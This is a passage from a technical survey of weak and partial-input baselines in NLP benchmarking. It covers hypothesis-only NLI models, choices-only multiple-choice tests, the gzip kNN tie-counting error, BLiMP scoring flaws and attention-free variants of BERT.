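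The tie on AG News is weaker evidence than it appears. Sada and colleagues scored Naive Bayes on 2,000 texts but the language models on only 500, so each language model score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. In a later part of the same study, which sends some texts to each model, Naive Bayes alone scores 85.6 percent and the language model 88.8. Naive Bayes was also trained on 10,000 labels, while the language models were trained on none. An 8-billion-parameter model that the team fine-tuned on labeled data scored 93.3 percent on AG News and 76.3 percent on 20 Newsgroups, where Naive Bayes scored 71.2.

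The same objection applies to their most striking result. On tweets about financial news, labeled bullish, bearish or neutral, Naive Bayes got 81.7 percent right and the 27-billion-parameter model 73.0. Naive Bayes cannot work without labels, yet Sada and colleagues describe this as a win for it even where none are available. Its training examples showed how the annotators separated neutral tweets from bullish ones, whereas the language model had no labeled examples to go on. The result shows that labeled data can be more useful than a large model. Fine-tuning a language model on the same data would help settle whether classifying tweets about stocks requires anything beyond word counts.

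The main argument for simple methods is now speed. In Cunha and colleagues' experiments, the large language models took on average 590 times as long to train and run as the classical methods. Sada and colleagues found that Naive Bayes on an ordinary processor ran 40 to 486 times as fast as a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on a graphics card, depending on the machines. For sorting millions of long documents by topic, it is often sensible to accept a score a point or two lower to save that much time.

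Some systems combine a simple classifier with a language model. *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (2025) uses logistic regression on TF-IDF features to estimate how likely each label is, then builds the language model's prompt from the plausible ones. In an earlier test of this system, the logistic regression alone outperformed several BERT-type models, though such classifiers weaken when examples are few or some classes are rare. Sada and colleagues let Naive Bayes answer whenever it was confident and sent the remaining texts to a language model. On Amazon reviews, sending 43 percent of the texts gave 97.2 percent accuracy, compared with 97.8 percent for sending them all.

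## Models that see only part of the input

The weak models in the previous section received the whole text but lacked some means of processing it. For a partial-input baseline, the researcher keeps the architecture unchanged, removes a chosen part of every training and test item, and trains a new model on what remains. If the task requires combining the removed and remaining parts, this model should score no higher than a rule that always gives the most common answer.

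### Inference without the first sentence

Natural language inference suits this kind of test. Each item pairs two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and is labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. For SNLI and MultiNLI, paid online workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. The labels are therefore almost evenly split, and the most common covers about 35 percent of the items.

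In 2018, two teams trained models on the hypothesis without the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as a collection of words and adjacent word pairs. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used InferSent, the sequence-reading encoder from the earlier sections. The last row of the table shows the strongest two-sentence network that Gururangan and colleagues retrained. "Matched" items come from the same kinds of text as the training data.

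| Model | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | MultiNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| fastText, hypothesis only | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| InferSent, hypothesis only | 69.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 |
| DIIN, both sentences | 86.5 | 77.0 | 76.5 |

Without access to the premise, fastText closes 63 percent of the gap between always predicting the most common label and the full model on SNLI, and 44 percent on matched MultiNLI. Max pooling scores 83.8 percent on SNLI, but about two thirds of its lead over the most common label was available to a classifier that never saw the premise.

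The workers' wording contained clues to the label. To contradict a photo caption, many wrote that the people in it were asleep or that nobody was there. Among the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, all 52 with the word "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88 percent of the 108 with "sleeping". Gururangan and colleagues found that workers often produced an entailed hypothesis by making the premise vaguer, so that a dog became an "animal" and a beach became "outdoors". For neutral hypotheses, which tended to be longer, they added a plausible detail or a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, because their worked example used "animals outdoors" for entailment and "to catch a stick" for neutral. No single cue covers many items, but the classifier can combine a large number of weak ones.

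Poliak and colleagues ran their baseline on ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. The relative gains were largest on the two datasets for which workers wrote the hypotheses. On SICK, where people labeled sentence pairs that already existed, the baseline did no better than guessing the most common label. In a dataset that researchers had built by swapping words for supposed paraphrases, the clue was whether the hypothesis was grammatical. Of 50 hypotheses the model correctly labeled as entailed, 88 percent were grammatical, compared with 20 percent of 50 it correctly labeled as not entailed.

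On another dataset, SPR, the baseline scored 86.6 percent, compared with 80.6 for the best published model that saw both sentences. Some of the baseline's success came from ordinary knowledge, since a reader can judge hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient" without a premise. A high partial-input score therefore shows that the hidden part was unnecessary for many items, but the reason may be either a quirk of the dataset or real knowledge.

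### Easy and hard items for models that compare two sentences

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into "easy" items, which fastText had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" items, which it had not. They retrained three strong networks (DAM, ESIM and DIIN) on the full training data and scored them on both groups. All three networks compare the premise with the hypothesis word by word.

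| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the networks "rely heavily on annotation artifacts", clues left by the way people made the data. The scores support a weaker claim. The hard items are the ones fastText gets wrong, so a network that only copied its cues would score near zero on them. The three networks scored between 56 and 73 percent, which they could not have done without using the premise. Hard items may also be harder for reasons unrelated to cues, such as ambiguous wording.

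The split also shows that cues can hide differences between architectures. DIIN leads DAM by 5.0 points on matched MultiNLI as a whole, but by 2.3 points on the easy items, which make up over half the test, and by 8.3 on the hard ones.

This pattern suggests that DIIN's advantage comes mostly from better use of the premise. The overall scores could not have shown this, because a network with an elaborate mechanism for comparing sentences may score higher just by classifying the second sentence better. The direct check is to train each architecture without the premise and see how much of its lead remains. Gururangan and colleagues did this for DAM and got results similar to fastText's.

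### Reading comprehension without the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied the same idea to tests in which a model answers a question about a passage. They left each architecture unchanged and made one part of the input uninformative. For a passage-only model they assigned questions at random, and for a question-only model they scrambled the passage but left the candidate answers in it.

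| Test | Architecture | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing names | Memory network | 35.0 | 29.1 | 24.1 |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | Gated attention reader | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | Memory network | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Who-did-What (news) | Gated attention reader | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
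| CNN (news) | Gated attention reader | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (encyclopedia), F1 score | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

On Who-did-What, where the model picks a missing person's name, a model that saw only the passage scored 52 percent. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the models memorized facts about particular people. The CNN test replaces all names with neutral labels, and partial-input models did much worse there.

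Many new architectures of the time were supposed to work by matching the question to the passage more closely. Kaushik and Lipton pointed out that, without these baselines, nobody could tell whether such a design matched the two texts better or only classified passages better. They suspected that publishing incentives were partly why few papers reported them, since reviewers wanted new architectures and a high baseline score made a dataset look worse.

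Some of the reported ties between partial-input and full models reflect weak full models. When the task was to fill in missing names, the memory network's question-only version came within six points of its full version. But the full gated attention reader scored 40 points higher than the full memory network, and lost 24 points without the passage. Reading the passage therefore helped on this test, and the memory network did it badly. On one of the twenty bAbI tasks, a set of short artificial stories, the passage-only network scored 60 percent and the full one 39. The full network could have learned to ignore the question, so this gap points to poor training.

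In their test of passage length, a memory network predicted missing names about as accurately from the last of 20 sentences (22.8 percent) as from all 20 (22.6 percent). Guessing among the ten candidate answers would score 10 percent, and the gated attention reader scored much higher than the memory network, so this result also does not establish that the other 19 sentences were useless.

### A shortcut that neither part reveals

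Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed" because its partial-input scores were so low. Feng and colleagues objected to this kind of conclusion, because a pattern may exist only in the combination of the two parts of the input.

A hypothesis-only baseline doesn't reveal the flaw in their earlier dataset, where the label replaces the premise, but a premise-only baseline would. They therefore built a second dataset whose flaw neither baseline reveals. They put one code word at the start of each premise (A, C or E) and another at the start of each hypothesis (B, D or F), and chose the pairs as follows.

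| Premise word | With B | With D | With F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label exactly once, so one code word alone gives no information about the label. A model that sees both words only has to memorize nine pairs. If these nine pairs are the whole dataset, both partial-input baselines score at chance and the full model scores 100 percent, although the task requires no understanding of language.

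Feng and colleagues looked for a natural example in SNLI. Their BERT classifier scored 88.28 percent with both sentences and 70.10 percent with the hypothesis alone. Adding the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised the score to 74.6 percent, a gain that equals 15 percent of the items the hypothesis-only model had missed. In one item, the premise describes a boy smiling at a camera and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". Adding the word "camera" changed the model's answer from entailment to contradiction, probably because people facing a camera in the training captions are usually smiling.

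A noun from the premise is arguably part of the evidence the task intends a model to use. If the premise ends in "toy train", that is a fair reason to believe that a boy "is playing with toys". Feng and colleagues count the gain from a single word as a shortcut because the word looks useless to a person. The distinction between evidence and a shortcut is not always so clear, but the camera case is hard to defend as inference.

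Gururangan and colleagues had also found that 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the other hypotheses. A model can check for this overlap without understanding either sentence, but it has to see both.

Dataset makers can also design a test to defeat partial-input baselines and still leave it easy. SWAG tests whether a model can choose how a described scene continues, and its wrong answers were selected so that a group of partial-input and simple classifiers could not tell them from the right ones. BERT, which reads the full input, soon solved it.

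### A shortcut that the full model need not take

Even when a partial-input baseline scores well, the full model may not use the same shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger tested this with the rewritten premises described in the first section. They edited only items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labeled correctly, so that the cues in each hypothesis pointed to the wrong label. For example, they changed a premise about a girl walking an ox through a green field to one about a girl riding it across the Sahara, which turned the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" from a contradiction into an entailment. A word-based classifier that saw both sentences scored 16 percent on the edited SNLI items, half of what guessing would give. The full model, RoBERTa, scored far higher, as reported earlier, so it was not relying on word cues alone.

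Its one poor result was on neutral items that had become entailments. Srikanth and Rudinger attribute confident failures to strong cues overriding the context.

The question takes a new form with current language models, because they don't have to be trained on SNLI or MultiNLI first. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all nouns from test items and measured the share of above-chance accuracy that a model kept. This is the share of the gap recovered, with accuracy on the unaltered test as the full score. Systems that answered without reasoning first kept 36 to 72 percent on MultiNLI but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fool strong models. The one reasoning model, Grok 4.7, kept 43 percent on MultiNLI and 38 percent on ANLI, but it was tested on only 400 items from each.

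The models may have seen MultiNLI during pretraining, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also built 368 new items from text published after September 1, 2026. Some imitated MultiNLI's style and others avoided its best-known cues. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy on the imitations than on the other items. When they removed function words such as "not" and "no" instead, the advantage reversed. Memorization cannot explain these results, so the language models respond to the cues. But the experiment shows only what the models use when words are missing, and they may rely on the cues much less when the premise is intact.

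### Answer choices without the question

For multiple-choice tests, the equivalent baseline gets only the answer choices, without the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to pick the correct answer from the choices alone and tested it on items it had not trained on.

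| Test | Guessing | Choices only, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, ten choices) | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate questions) | 10 | 34 |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50 | 83 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag (corrected part of HellaSwag) | 25 | 93 |

A language model wrote the extra wrong answers in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that this made the correct ones easier to pick out. These scores measure how much the right and wrong answers differ statistically. They overstate how much an ordinary model gains from those differences, because an ordinary model can't train on the choices. When prompted without fine-tuning, the same Qwen model scored 23 percent on MMLU-Pro.

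HellaSwag matters most for architecture studies, because researchers often use it to score small models. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) scored models on it by the likelihood of each answer, with and without the passage. About 68 percent of the predictions stayed the same. Their figures imply that Llama 3.2 1B scored about 62 percent with the passage and 47 percent without it, so it kept about 59 percent of its lead over guessing when it saw only the answers. For OLMo 2 32B, the scores were about 87 and 65 percent, and it kept about 65 percent of its lead.

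These results change the floor for an architecture comparison. On HellaSwag, a small model that cannot connect an answer with the passage may still score in the forties, partly because an early language model wrote the wrong answers. Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check every item and found grammatical errors or typos in 69 percent of the sets of wrong answers but in only 24 percent of the correct answers. A researcher who uses 25 percent as the floor will therefore credit the small model with an ability it lacks.

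Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve language models only the answer choices, without the questions, for 1,000 items from each of three tests. All the models clearly beat guessing. GPT-5 scored 55.7 percent on ARC, a school science test. GPT-4.1's score was higher when it reasoned first than when it answered directly: 51.8 versus 49.1 percent on ARC, and 48.8 versus 45.7 percent on MMLU.

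Some correct answers came from crude shortcuts. From a list of "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. It failed once the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove. But in their written reasoning, models more often recalled facts, rejected false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When models tried to guess the question on ARC, their guess matched the original 83 percent of the time if they answered the item correctly and 9 percent if they did not. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen the questions before. Still, a student who can reconstruct the question from the answers knows something about the subject, as with the sentient experts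 in SPR.

### Filtering out the guessable items

Removing the items that one model can answer from the choices alone can leave many that other models can still answer that way. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this filter on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options of each item in eight random orders, without the question, and removed the items it got right at least five times. Without the questions, Haiku scored 20.4 percent on the remaining 8,128 items, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3 percent.

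A model can also beat 25 percent without reading the options if it favors a position that often holds the correct answer. Ovcharov estimated the score from this habit alone as

$$\text{habit} = \sum_{j} q_j\, g_j$$

where $q_j$ is the share of the model's answers in position $j$ and $g_j$ the share of correct answers there. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2 percent without the question and looked like a successful guesser. It had answered "A" on 92 percent of the items, which by itself earns 28.7. For GPT-5.6, habit explained 25.0 of the 51.5 points, and the other 26.5 came from the content of the options. Ovcharov found no sign that the stronger models were remembering the published exam, since they did no better on items whose wording they could partly reproduce.

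Haiku's score fell below chance because the filter kept items on which its preferred option was wrong. Gururangan and colleagues had warned of a similar effect in inference data. If a researcher deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then predicts the other two labels. GoldenSwag is another example. It was harder than HellaSwag for prompted models but easier for a fine-tuned one.

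The format of the options made more difference than filtering. In LEXam, a collection of law-exam questions, the four-choice items have options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. Models scored at chance on these items in Ovcharov's test without the question. Researchers can also withhold the choices and have the model write its own answer. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of twelve language models on four medical tests, reports that this widened the gap between smaller and larger models from 10.1 to 13.4 points, so multiple choice had understated the gap. Written answers are harder to use with the small models common in architecture research, which often cannot produce an answer in a usable form. For that reason, Chizhov and colleagues scored their small models only by likelihood.

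## High scores for trivial methods that came from scoring errors

Errors in the grading code can also inflate a weak baseline's score. In two cases, from 2023 and 2025, a trivial method seemed to match trained neural networks, but much of its score came from how the code handled ties.

### Sorting texts with a file compressor

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *“Low-Resource” Text Classification*, classified texts with gzip, a common file-compression program, without any training. When a string repeats, gzip stores a short pointer to the earlier copy. Two texts that share many words therefore take less space when compressed together than two unrelated texts of the same size, so the compressed size gives a rough measure of similarity.

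Write $C(x)$ for the length in bytes of a text $x$ after compression, and $xy$ for the two texts joined end to end. Let $m$ be the smaller and $M$ the larger of the two separate lengths $C(x)$ and $C(y)$. The normalized compression distance is

$$d(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - m}{M}$$

The numerator is the number of extra bytes the compressor needs for the longer text after it has processed the shorter one. Dividing by the size of the longer text keeps long texts from being rated as distant from every other text. The result is near 0 for copies and near 1 for unrelated texts.

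Jiang later gave an example in a blog post, *gzip+kNN*. A sentence about a tiny flying robot and a sentence about a swimming medal each compress to 72 bytes. When each is joined to a third sentence, about a flying microrobot, the robot pair compresses to 122 bytes and the medal pair to 130. Every other term in the formula is the same for both, so the robot sentence is closer to the third.

For each test text, the classifier then computes the distance to every labeled training text and predicts the most common label among the $k$ closest. Jiang and colleagues used $k = 2$ throughout.

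In the published results, gzip scored 93.7 percent on AG News, the test of four news topics. That was higher than eight of the nine neural networks that the team trained and just below BERT's 94.4. Gzip also beat BERT on all five datasets that were far from BERT's training text, four of them in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi, Filipino and Swahili. The same vote using only the length of each text scored 27.5 percent on AG News, so gzip was not merely matching texts of similar size.

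### Two neighbors, two chances

With two neighbors, the vote is tied whenever their labels differ. Suppose a headline about a computer maker's holiday sales compresses to 100 bytes and its correct label is Business. One training headline, labeled Sci/Tech, compresses to 90 bytes alone and to 150 when joined with the sales headline, so its distance is (150 − 90)/100, or 0.60. Another, labeled Business, compresses to 80 bytes alone and to 144 when joined with the sales headline, so its distance is 0.64. All other training headlines are farther away, so Sci/Tech and Business get one vote each.

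A working classifier has to pick one label. Following the nearer headline gives Sci/Tech, which is wrong, and choosing at random is right half the time. The code behind the published results counted the item as correct because one of the tied labels was right, and it would have done the same if the correct label had been Sci/Tech. The 14-line program printed in the paper does pick a single label, but the published scores were not computed that way.

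Ken Schutte found the problem when he reran the experiments, and published his code and results as *Reimplentation of npc_gzip of gzip + knn*. When he counted an item as correct if either of the two nearest neighbors had the right label, he got the published 93.7 percent on AG News and came close to the published scores on most of the other datasets. The next table compares the published scores with his scores for a single nearest neighbor, which avoids ties. The BERT scores are from Jiang and colleagues.

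| Dataset | gzip, as published | gzip, one neighbor | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7 | 87.6 | 94.4 |
| DBpedia | 97.0 | 94.2 | 99.2 |
| Yahoo Answers | 63.8 | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 68.5 | 60.7 | 86.8 |
| Kinyarwanda news | 89.1 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| Kirundi news | 90.5 | 85.8 | 87.9 |
| Swahili news | 92.7 | 85.0 | 89.7 |
| Sogou news (Chinese in Latin letters) | 97.5 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
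| Dengue texts in Filipino | 99.8 | 99.9 | 97.9 |

With one neighbor, gzip beats BERT only on the Filipino dataset, which has a separate fault described below. On AG News, it beats two of the nine neural networks. Using more neighbors helps a little. Schutte's best result on AG News was 89.8 percent, with 35 or more neighbors and ties broken by dropping the farthest neighbor until one label leads. A linear classifier on word counts had the same score in the original comparison.

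The size of the error depends on how often the neighbors disagree. Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, worked out the expected accuracy when a coin flip settles each tie. For two neighbors it is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(O + P)$$

where $O$ is the optimistic accuracy, which counts a tie as correct whenever the right label is among the tied ones, and $P$ is the pessimistic accuracy, which counts every tie as wrong. On AG News, $O$ is 93.7 percent, and Schutte's result for random tie-breaking is 86.3, so $P$ must be about 78.9. The neighbors therefore split between the right label and a wrong one on about 15 percent of the headlines.

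The optimistic rule also raises the score expected from random guessing. If the two neighbors were random training texts and the four labels were equally common, at least one neighbor would have the right label $1 - (3/4)^2$, or 44 percent, of the time. The published score should therefore be compared with 44 percent rather than the usual 25 percent.

In a blog post, Jiang defends the method as documented, since an appendix to the paper says that the scores are the "maximum possible accuracy". The choice of two neighbors came from a rule of thumb that sets $k$ near the square root of the number of training examples, applied to the experiments with five examples per class. Jiang says ties were not broken at random because that would have meant repeating hundreds of experiments, but Opitz's formula gives the average result without repetition. Jiang concedes that comparing gzip's upper bound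 with the ordinary scores of other methods was unfair, and adds results with random tie-breaking. Among the full datasets, gzip then comes first only on Sogou news, according to Jiang. Schutte's single-neighbor result there ties with BERT.

The neural networks' scores were inflated too, because Jiang and colleagues tuned the networks on the test set, as they acknowledge. Nobody has measured by how much, so the corrected comparison may still be slightly unfair to gzip.

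### Test texts that the classifier had already seen

Schutte also looked for test texts that appeared word for word in the training data. He found none in the large English datasets, but the training set contained 24 percent of the distinct test texts in Kinyarwanda news, 90 percent in Kirundi news, and all of them in the Filipino dataset.

Such copies help a nearest-neighbor method because the closest text to a test item is its copy, with the label attached. They also help a network that has memorized its training data, so BERT's 97.9 percent on the Filipino dataset is as uninformative as gzip's 99.9 percent.

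The cause was a bug in the script that loads the dataset from Hugging Face, a site that hosts data and models. The script read the training file twice, so the test set had 4,015 texts instead of the 500 listed in the paper's description of the data. A user, selfhwa, reported the problem to the site in *Test data split maybe wrong?*, and another, sabilmakbar, corrected the script in *Fix the file pointer in Dataset Loading for Test Split*. The script now loads 500 test texts. Jiang's post describes gzip's result on the corrected dataset as bad.

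### Word counts on the same datasets

Correcting the scores shows that gzip is a poor classifier, but the datasets may still be easy. Opitz tested this with two methods that ignore word order. One keeps the vote and replaces the compression distance with word overlap. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words longer than three letters in two texts, the distance is

$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

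The other is a linear classifier trained on TF-IDF word counts. The table gives average accuracy on seven of the datasets, excluding the Filipino one.

| Method | Ties counted as correct | Ties broken at random | One neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip distance | 82.0 | 73.0 | 75.4 |
| Word-overlap distance | 83.5 | 74.4 | 76.5 |

The trained word-count classifier averaged 87.8 percent and BERT 88.1. Neither depends on a vote, so the change in scoring doesn't affect either result. Word overlap does slightly better than gzip under every rule, which suggests that gzip's score came from shared words rather than subtler patterns that only a compressor can detect. Word overlap is also much faster. With 100 training examples per class, Opitz needed about 16 hours to classify the DBpedia test set with gzip and about five minutes with word overlap.

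Four of these seven datasets are therefore nearly as easy as the gzip paper made them look. On Swahili news and the smaller Reuters news set, word counts scored within a point of BERT. On the Kinyarwanda and Kirundi sets, they scored higher than BERT, which was not pretrained on either language. On Ohsumed, a set of medical abstracts in 23 classes, BERT led by six points.

The claim that gzip excels when labels are scarce held up less well. With five labeled texts per class, gzip with one neighbor beat BERT on Kinyarwanda news, 34.0 percent to 24.0, and on Swahili news, 42.6 to 39.6. But the word-count classifier, a simpler and older baseline, beat both methods, scoring 46.1 percent on Kinyarwanda and 63.9 on Swahili, which makes gzip's wins over BERT less impressive.

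### Choosing the grammatical sentence by word frequency

The second case concerns BLiMP, a test of English grammar. It consists of 67 subtasks, each with 1,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences that a program generated from templates. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and a model gets the pair right if it assigns that sentence the higher probability. Guessing should score 50 percent. BLiMP is a standard test in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on no more text than a child or adolescent might encounter. The larger track allows 100 million words and the smaller one 10 million.

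Păpușoi and Nisioi (2025), in *A Comparison of Elementary Baselines for BabyLM*, scored each sentence by adding up how common its words are. In the better of their two versions, a word that occurs $c$ times in a corpus of $N$ words contributes

$$3 + \log_{10}\left(10^6 \cdot c/N\right)$$

and a word the corpus lacks contributes nothing. The score takes no account of grammar or word order. The table compares it with trained models on the 10-million-word track.

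| Model | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word frequency | 0.663 |
| Models of the last one to five words | 0.627–0.634 |
| LSTMs, depending on how they split words | 0.607–0.661 |
| GPT-BERT, a transformer that won the 2024 challenge | 0.787–0.796 |

GPT-BERT scored 0.803 with a different mix of training text. Taken at face value, the word-frequency score closes more than half of the gap between guessing and GPT-BERT, and LSTMs do no better than word frequency.

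In 22 of the 67 subtasks, however, the two sentences contain the same words in a different order. An example is "Roger has noticed whose rivers?" and the ungrammatical "Whose has Roger noticed rivers?" A sum over words must give both the same score, and the official evaluation code counted equal scores as correct. The word-frequency method therefore got full marks on all 22 subtasks. On the remaining 45 it averaged 0.498, which is chance, and the two parts add up to the published figure:

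$$\frac{22 \times 1 + 45 \times 0.498}{67} = 0.663$$

With half credit for ties, the total would be 0.499, and the share of the gap recovered would fall from more than half to zero. Păpușoi and Nisioi recounted only BLiMP, so the method's score of 0.661 on a supplementary test of dialogue and questions, well above that of every LSTM, remains unexplained.

The evaluation code for the 2025 challenge still counted ties as correct. To show the effect, the two researchers built a dummy model that assigns both sentences of a pair the same score. It gives every word it reads a probability of one and every other word a probability of zero. At some positions the code then computes an invalid number, which makes the totals for both sentences invalid. The evaluator treats this as a tie, so the dummy scored 100.0. A variant that avoids invalid numbers scored 99.69, because a few pairs no longer tied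 exactly. A real model that produced only invalid numbers because its training had failed would presumably also have earned a perfect score.

The rule hardly affects ordinary language models, which almost never give two different sentences exactly the same probability. GPT-BERT's lead is therefore real, and so is its weakness on some subtasks with reordered words. But even without ties, small differences on this test are poor evidence about architecture. Changing only how the LSTM split words into tokens moved its score by as much as 5.4 points. The same short-context models scored about 3 to 4 points higher when trained on 10 million words than when trained on 100 million.

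### Rules that solve a subtask without grammar

BLiMP also has real shortcuts. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple rule for each subtask that uses only the presence or position of words, the last letters of a word or the length of the sentence. In one subtask, the rule is to choose the sentence without the word "ever", and in another it is to choose the shorter sentence.

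The rules averaged 84.35 percent on BLiMP and solved 14 of its 67 subtasks perfectly. On Zorro, a similar test with a vocabulary suited to models trained on speech to children, they averaged 93.97 percent and solved 14 of 23 subtasks perfectly. BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on such speech, scored 60.7 percent on BLiMP and 78.9 percent on Zorro.

The three reordering subtasks on which GPT-BERT did worst allow a direct comparison between a scoring error and a shortcut.

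| Subtask | Word frequency, ties correct | Word frequency, ties half right | Hand-written rule | GPT-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier such as "all" | 100 | 50 | about 96 | 24 |
| Echo questions ("noticed whose rivers?") | 100 | 50 | 100 | 34 |
| Questions about part of a subject clause | 100 | 50 | about 82 | 36 |

For echo questions, the rule is to choose the sentence that doesn't begin with "Wh". This rule picks one sentence from every pair and is always right, so no change to the scoring code would lower its score.

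But 84 percent overstates what a model could gain from these rules, because the researchers could see the answers and chose a separate rule for each subtask. Some of the rules contradict each other. In the two subtasks that contrast "that" with a question word and whose sentences have no missing phrase, the right choice is always the sentence without the question word. In the two matching subtasks where a phrase is missing, the right choice is always the sentence with it. A model that always avoided question words would therefore get the first two subtasks right and the other two wrong, and average 50 percent. BabyBERTa came close to this, scoring about 91 percent on the first two and 22 percent on the others, for an average of 57. Because BLiMP includes both kinds of subtask, its scores reveal the shortcut unless only the first two are reported.

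The shortcut is more serious when a model can learn it from ordinary text. Four of the six subtasks on subject-verb agreement put the subject and verb next to each other, so a model of adjacent words can handle them. The other two insert a second noun as a distraction. A model that used only the last few words, trained on 3.1 billion words of news, scored almost as high as neural models on the first four subtasks but far below chance on the other two. Only those two test whether a model can connect distant words, although a rule to agree with the leftmost noun would still succeed on them.

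One baseline in this study resembles the gzip error. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues combined a model of word sequences with a model of part-of-speech sequences and counted an item as correct if either model was right. They labeled the result an oracle and warned that it was not a fair comparison, but they also took its high scores as a further sign that the subtasks test surface patterns. The combination scored 68.3 percent on BLiMP. The separate models scored 50.7 and 37.9 percent, and if their errors were unrelated, at least one would be right about 69 percent of the time. Under the same scoring rule, two independent random guesses would score 75 percent on average.

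The part-of-speech model's score was probably too low because of ties. This study's scoring rule requires the grammatical sentence to be strictly more probable, so a tie counts as wrong. "Himself" and "herself" are the same part of speech, so the model has no basis for preferring either. It scored 8 percent on the subtask that tests the gender of such pronouns. The BabyLM evaluator would have given it nearly full marks for the same output.

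### Checks on the scorer and on the task

A quick way to test the scoring of a two-way benchmark is to swap the right and wrong answers and score the same predictions again. The two accuracies should add up to 100 percent. The hand-written rules pass, with 84 and 16. The word-frequency method would score about 66 on BLiMP and about 67 with the answers swapped, and the extra 33 points are the share of items that tied, 22 out of 67. The dummy model would score 100 both times. For a test with more than two options, a researcher can treat each option as correct in turn and add up an item's points. The total should be one, but a tied item in the gzip experiment got two.

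A system that ignores the input should also score at the level of guessing. Păpușoi and Nisioi's baseline, which assigned random probabilities, got 0.543 on BLiMP. Chance alone could explain a deviation of well under one point on tens of thousands of pairs, so the result suggested a scoring error. Counting ties as correct cannot be the only cause, because that can only raise a score, and the same baseline got 0.430 on the supplementary test.

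A method that ignores order cannot score above 50 percent on pairs that differ only in order, so its scores of 100 percent on 22 subtasks were enough to show that the scoring was faulty. Likewise, counting the test texts and searching for exact copies would have revealed the problem with the Filipino dataset before anyone trained a model.

If a high score survives these checks, the task itself may be easy. Opitz's word counts are strong evidence of this because their accuracy does not depend on how ties are broken and they do well on several datasets. For BLiMP, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend comparing models on sentences that linguists wrote by hand, which vary more in structure than sentences from templates. They built 2,391 pairs from 519 such sentence types and found that all the models they tested fell further below human judgments than on BLiMP. A model that uses only the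 two preceding words, with a correction for word frequency and sentence length, did about as well as BabyBERTa. But that model was trained on 100 million words and BabyBERTa's smallest version on about 5 million, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data.

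## Language models with attention removed or replaced by fixed mixing

Researchers can also make a weak model by disabling part of a strong one, for example by replacing a transformer's attention with fixed mixing or removing token mixing.

### BERT without attention

Lee-Thorp, Ainslie and colleagues (2021), in *FNet*, ran this experiment on BERT. They kept its feed-forward layers, which transform each token's vector separately, and swapped the attention layers for something simpler. Their main model, FNet, uses the Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing. For $N$ token vectors $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$ it computes

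$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i\, nk/N}$$

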